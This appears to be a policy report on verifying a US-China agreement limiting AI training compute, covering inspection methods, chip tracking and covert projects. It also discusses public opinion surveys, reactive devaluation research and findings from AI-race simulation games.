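An auditor can catch cheating by rerunning a small random sample of jobs. If she reruns 1 percent of them, an owner who runs 500 forbidden jobs has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, points out that this favours the inspectors, because a government that wants to cheat in secret fails if they catch it once. False alarms are a bigger worry. A mismatch between the original result and the rerun might come from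 cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, an agreement would soon collapse, but if they did not, a cheat could blame a malfunction. The draft recommends that the two governments agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

Inspectors could also limit how fast data leaves a group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger updates the group would need to exchange to join a big training run. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code.

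Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways of detecting secret projects. He suggests asylum for informants' families, and rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because the defector who revealed its scale came forward 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons.

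### How small a project could escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined what would reveal data centres of different sizes. The last two columns of the table give a rough estimate of how long each data centre would take to reach the training limits in two proposed treaties if its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ operations and ControlAI's is 10²⁷.

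| Size in H100-equivalents | What gives it away | Time to reach MIRI's limit | Time to reach ControlAI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts of power and cooling | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

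Satellites can find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Satellites might miss a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

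Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI's data support this advice. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, while its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that even after more tracing, about a million chips might still have no known owner.

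The AI Futures Project's forecasters are more optimistic in Plan A, their July 2026 scenario for a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, 30,000 would stay hidden. A secret project using those chips could break MIRI's limit in a day. But the forecasters calculate that a country using only its hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a limit that is easy to break in secret can still prevent the outcome MIRI fears most. The decade estimate is uncertain, however. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that many of its members had different intuitions.

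### Is an AI agreement impossible to verify?

McGuire wrote in spring 2026 that any agreement China accepted "would be impossible to verify", without explaining why. Harack and colleagues agree that nobody today could verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute. But they think five years of serious effort would make it possible, even if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. Verification devices outside the chips might take as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to redesign the chips and then replace the old ones.

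Other estimates are similar or shorter. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure monitor for existing chips in under two years, though most of the methods they studied needed years of research. Plan A allows one to two years for its monitoring equipment. Many of these forecasts come from people who want an agreement, and the forecasts assume that someone starts and funds the work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they still expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

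Scher and Thiergart also reply to McGuire that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and, if doubts remained, insist that the owner switch the chips off. Governments could therefore start checking an agreement almost immediately if both let inspectors in. McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith, so he presumably doubts that it would grant this access. If inspectors are kept out, he is right about limits on training, because satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. His claim about verification therefore depends largely on a prediction that Beijing would refuse access.

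McGuire's word "any" is also too broad. Other countries would quickly notice if a lab broke a promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models, because the weights would be public. His own plan relies on China fearing detection, which implies that verification is difficult now but possible in principle.

### Problems that get harder with time

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. MIRI cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and a site too small for satellites to recognise could train it in a month. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of improvement at once.

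MIRI would restrict AI research, but research is even harder to monitor than training. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes more chips, which makes developers easier to notice. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could also interview many of them. Interviews will reveal less as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will employ fewer people who might talk.

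A violator could also split its chips among many small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that the draft treaty, which leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, did not adequately address training spread across many such clusters. Matching a site of 10,000 chips would take 625 clusters of 16, and coordinating them would be slow and create more chances for someone to notice.

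Existing chips are a problem from the first day of an agreement. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips in China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents above the low end, so Beijing could leave hundreds of thousands of chips out of its declaration without contradicting any public evidence. ChinaTalk hopes that Washington secretly has a better count. Beijing may not have a full count either, if companies such as Moonshot have evaded its import controls.

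New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory those processors need. However, chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces can go from factory to data centre without leaving China, so American inspectors would need access to SMIC's plants. They would know where to look, since a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present. But they could not rely on monitoring features inside Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors could not rely on those inside Nvidia's, because nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

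Open-weight models weaken inspection. Inspectors could restrict declared data centres to approved models, but a hidden site could run any published model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a published model could do AI research well, every hidden project could use it for that research. Publication does help verification in one way, because foreign governments can test an open model themselves. Scher suggests that an unexplained jump in ability would be a reason to investigate. It would not prove cheating, because nobody can predict precisely how much ability a given amount of compute should produce.

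### What each government would have to open

China could gain a lot from mutual inspection because it would learn whether American labs were keeping to the limits, which matters more to the country that is behind. Astral Codex Ten adds that an enforced tie would suit Beijing better than a race it is losing. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that verification equipment would add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

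Beijing would also have reasons to refuse. Inspections could expose its companies' models, its military's use of AI and its smuggled chips. A full list of data centres would also give a rival its targets, and some American strategists openly propose sabotaging a rival's AI projects. Beijing already suspects American hardware, and in 2025 it accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Gizmodo's *The U.S. Has Allegedly Super Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips* quotes Nvidia's denial that it installs kill switches or spyware. Taps that both sides can examine, and that release only hashes, would partly address this fear.

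The United States would have to give Chinese inspectors the same access to American data centres that American inspectors would get in China, including to data centres that hold unreleased models. It would probably also have to share Nvidia's sales records and account for chips on classified networks. China would have more reason to worry about missing chips, because the United States has about six times as much compute. If each country hid 1.5 percent of its chips, the secret American project would be about six times as large as the Chinese one.

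Harack and colleagues propose two ways to make verification easier to accept. Governments could keep AI computers away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it. They could also build a neutral data centre together and rerun confidential work there, without either side seeing the other's data. They would have to agree on a location, and each might worry that the other could seize the site if the agreement broke down.

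Even a treaty that guarantees access may not lead to inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power, perhaps because demanding an inspection amounts to an accusation. An AI agreement would be more likely to work if inspectors routinely visited every large data centre, because neither government would have to accuse the other to get an inspection.

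## Surveys, experiments and simulation games

Governments would still have to guess what a rival wants when deciding whether to ask for inspections and whether to believe the results. Researchers have studied such guesses directly by polling people in both countries, running experiments and having players act out an AI race. They have learned a good deal about how people form beliefs about a rival, but much less about what Beijing wants.

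### The Chinese and American public

The closest comparison is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 adults in each of seven countries, including China and the United States. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. A proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either the government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Varying these features let Lundgren and Tallberg measure how much each one affected people's choices.

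Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and both Chinese and American respondents wanted governments rather than companies in charge. Americans clearly preferred proposals that put safety first. Chinese respondents leaned slightly the same way, but a difference of that size would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if they had no preference. Chinese respondents also preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and people in the other five countries favoured international rules. There is therefore no obvious popular demand for a treaty in the two countries that matter most. But the survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might answer differently about a limit on superintelligence.

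Other surveys suggest a wider gap between the two countries, though their questions are less comparable. *China's Last Bus*, in Asterisk, takes figures on general attitudes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports a survey of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities. The American figures on extinction come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

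| Question | China | United States | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI do more good than harm? | Over 85% of the public and 80% of the students said yes | Under 45% of the public said yes | The students are an elite group |
| Should developers pause work on the most powerful models? | 27.4% said yes | 51% said yes in one poll, 58–61% in another | Wording and sampling |
| How serious is the risk of extinction? | The students ranked AI lowest among possible threats to humanity | 70% of voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates called it a global priority | Ranking threats is not the same as agreeing with a statement |

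According to *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, the Chinese figure on a pause comes from the Center for Long-Term AI. Zeng Yi, who runs the centre, favours slowing down, so he had no obvious reason to understate support for a pause. The two American polls, both from 2023, used almost the same question, but their results differed by 7 to 10 points. Wording clearly matters, but it probably doesn't explain a gap of at least 23 points between the countries. All these answers about a pause predate Mythos and the rogue agents of 2026, which may have changed minds in both countries.

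Students' views are a poor guide to those of the wider public. Harvard undergraduates were much less likely than American voters to call extinction a global priority, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that elite respondents in general put less weight on safety. The Chinese students ranked AI last among the threats but showed some openness to a deal, with 61 percent saying that making AI safe would require cooperation between the United States and China.

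### How far to trust answers given in China

People in China have reasons to keep some opinions to themselves. Wang (2026) argues that the country's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent", and censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. Asterisk suggests that optimism can also hide fear in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. People may embrace AI eagerly because they worry about being left behind.

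Answers that match official policy are the hardest to interpret. For example, 85 percent of the students backed government regulation of AI, which their government also supports. But the same students named surveillance as their main worry about AI, and people are unlikely to say that to please the authorities. The polls are probably a fair guide to everyday hopes and worries, and least reliable on subjects where Beijing has a firm position.

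The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that 73 percent of mainland Chinese see the United States as a threat to national security, mainly because of trade and economics. A survey described in OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025) found no agreement on whether China should dominate the world or share its leadership. This is mild evidence that not all of China wants dominance. But public opinion is weak evidence of the Party's aims, because Xi does not need to win an election to pursue them.

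### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers contain very little about China. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 4,260 researchers worldwide in mid-2024. Only about 300 of them, 8 percent of those who named a country, worked in China, and all of them had to answer in English. Asked what worried them most about AI, 3 percent of respondents worldwide named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control. If researchers in China answered like everyone else, about nine of them named existential risk, far too few to support any conclusion about Chinese opinion.

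In a 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of AI leading to human extinction or something similar at 5 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This seems to show much more alarm, but both results can be true because a person can think disaster is 5 percent likely and still worry more about fraud or misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. AI Impacts replies that it asked the question in four ways and got similar answers.

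*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes an interview with a professor from China, who said that people there think rapid self-improvement by AI is impossible or years away. The professor called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented". This fits the government's plans to spread AI through the economy, but it is one person's impression.

### The same offer from a different sender

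During the Cold War, researchers stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic cuts to American and Soviet nuclear weapons, changing only who had supposedly proposed it. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent of people thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Psychologists call this tendency to value a proposal less because it comes from an opponent reactive devaluation, and Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, treats it as a barrier to settling disputes.

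*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same tendency during a continuing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. Jewish hawks also thought a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for their side and good for the Palestinians. An American hawk might likewise distrust an AI treaty because American doves drafted it.

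People who don't know what a plan would do can reasonably suspect a trap if a rival likes it. But in an assurance game both sides gain from the same deal, so the rival's approval isn't a sign of harm. American sceptics who expect China to welcome a treaty because it plans to cheat, and Chinese commentators who see American calls for a slowdown as containment, may each be right, but they would have better grounds for suspicion if they could point to particular terms in the proposal. The 80 percent approval for the unnamed analysts suggests that people would judge a draft from neutral experts more fairly than one from either government.

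### Guessing what a rival fears

Diplomats often hear that they should put themselves in the other side's shoes. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested how well people do this, using 839 Americans and two issues, climate change and illegal immigration:

1. Half of the participants described their own view of one issue. They rated nine kinds of harm that it might cause, such as physical injury or financial loss, and ten emotions that it might provoke.
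2. The other half answered the same questions as they thought "people who are concerned" about the issue would. Some guessed the emotions first, in case understanding feelings helped them to understand fears.
3. Landau-Wells took the answers of people who were at least moderately concerned and worked out the range of realistic combinations, leaving out extreme cases. A guess inside that range counted as accurate.
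4. She compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers, to see whether people did better than they would have done without thinking.

On average, participants hit the realistic range more often than random answers did, but only because of those who thought the issue was dangerous themselves. The others hit it less often than random answers did, though their misses were closer. They seem to have been trying but to have had the wrong idea of how a worried person thinks. Sharing a party or an ideology mattered less than sharing a belief about the danger, and guessing the emotions first did not help.

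These were Americans guessing about other Americans, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Guessing what China's leaders fear should be harder. An analyst who regards American power as benign may struggle to see why Beijing fears it. One who thinks losing control of AI is science fiction may wrongly assume that Chinese officials who mention it are only pretending to worry about it.

Trying harder to see the rival's side can backfire. Landau-Wells describes an experiment by Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek in which Americans and Chinese people considered an adversary's point of view. Doing so made some participants respond more aggressively to the same action and others less aggressively, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) therefore recommends looking for information about a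 rival's views instead of imagining them.

Abbe also reports that Americans tend to explain behaviour by character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. If so, Americans may be too quick to blame chip smuggling on the Party's nature when profit would explain it. But these are averages across populations, and may not describe the officials who make decisions. And although East Asians tend to consider more causes, Abbe finds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China.

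Power can also distort judgement. *The Damocles Delusion* describes experiments in which people who felt powerful perceived greater threats. In American Cold War documents, signs that officials felt powerful were also associated with greater fear of the Soviet Union and China. If this also holds for AI, a larger lead could make US officials more afraid of China and less willing to use the lead for safety, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner propose.

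Governments usually judge a rival in groups, which may make first impressions harder to correct. In another experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less after receiving new information. Costly signals may therefore work less well than the theory suggests. In a laboratory game run by other researchers, suspicious players tried to reassure each other but cooperated much less than the theory predicted. Their success depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start.

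### Western players as Beijing

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that transforms society. There are usually four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn they choose policies and divide up their research effort, in secret if they like, and a facilitator decides what happens. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

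When research was public, the companies almost always raced. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Players agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and signed treaties with strong verification.

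The rules partly explain this. The game starts the teams in something like a race and sets conditions for winning. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it wants to cheat, which reminds them that cheating is an option. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game, mainly as a teaching tool. They have standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so "few" and "common" are impressions rather than counts.

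Most of the players were American or European, and many worked on AI or were training to. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China. Players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and the facilitators were not sure that even the confident portrayals were accurate.

These players portrayed Beijing as steadier than Washington and at least as careful about safety. They also treated the Chinese company as an arm of the state, and those playing it often sat with the government team without being told to. Neither portrayal is evidence about China, and a game in which Westerners played a reckless Beijing would be equally poor evidence that China is reckless. If Western players believe that Chinese labs do whatever the Party wants, the labs in the game will obey. The real Moonshot, however, appears to have evaded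 Beijing's import controls.

Running the games made the facilitators more afraid that an AI race would cause a war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if a treaty protected the autonomy of Western countries. They may have been right to change their minds, but most of the players they watched were Westerners imagining how China would act.

Organisers could learn more by having Chinese and Western teams each play both governments. If the Western team raced when playing Beijing and the Chinese team bargained, the difference would show how much the result depended on the players' beliefs. Scholars and students from China would still be poor substitutes for Xi, but they might know which offers he would find insulting.

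The US government could also use these methods to test its own judgement. It could give some analysts a Chinese proposal with the author's name removed and give others the original. If the first group rated it much higher, officials would know how much the author's identity had lowered the second group's ratings.
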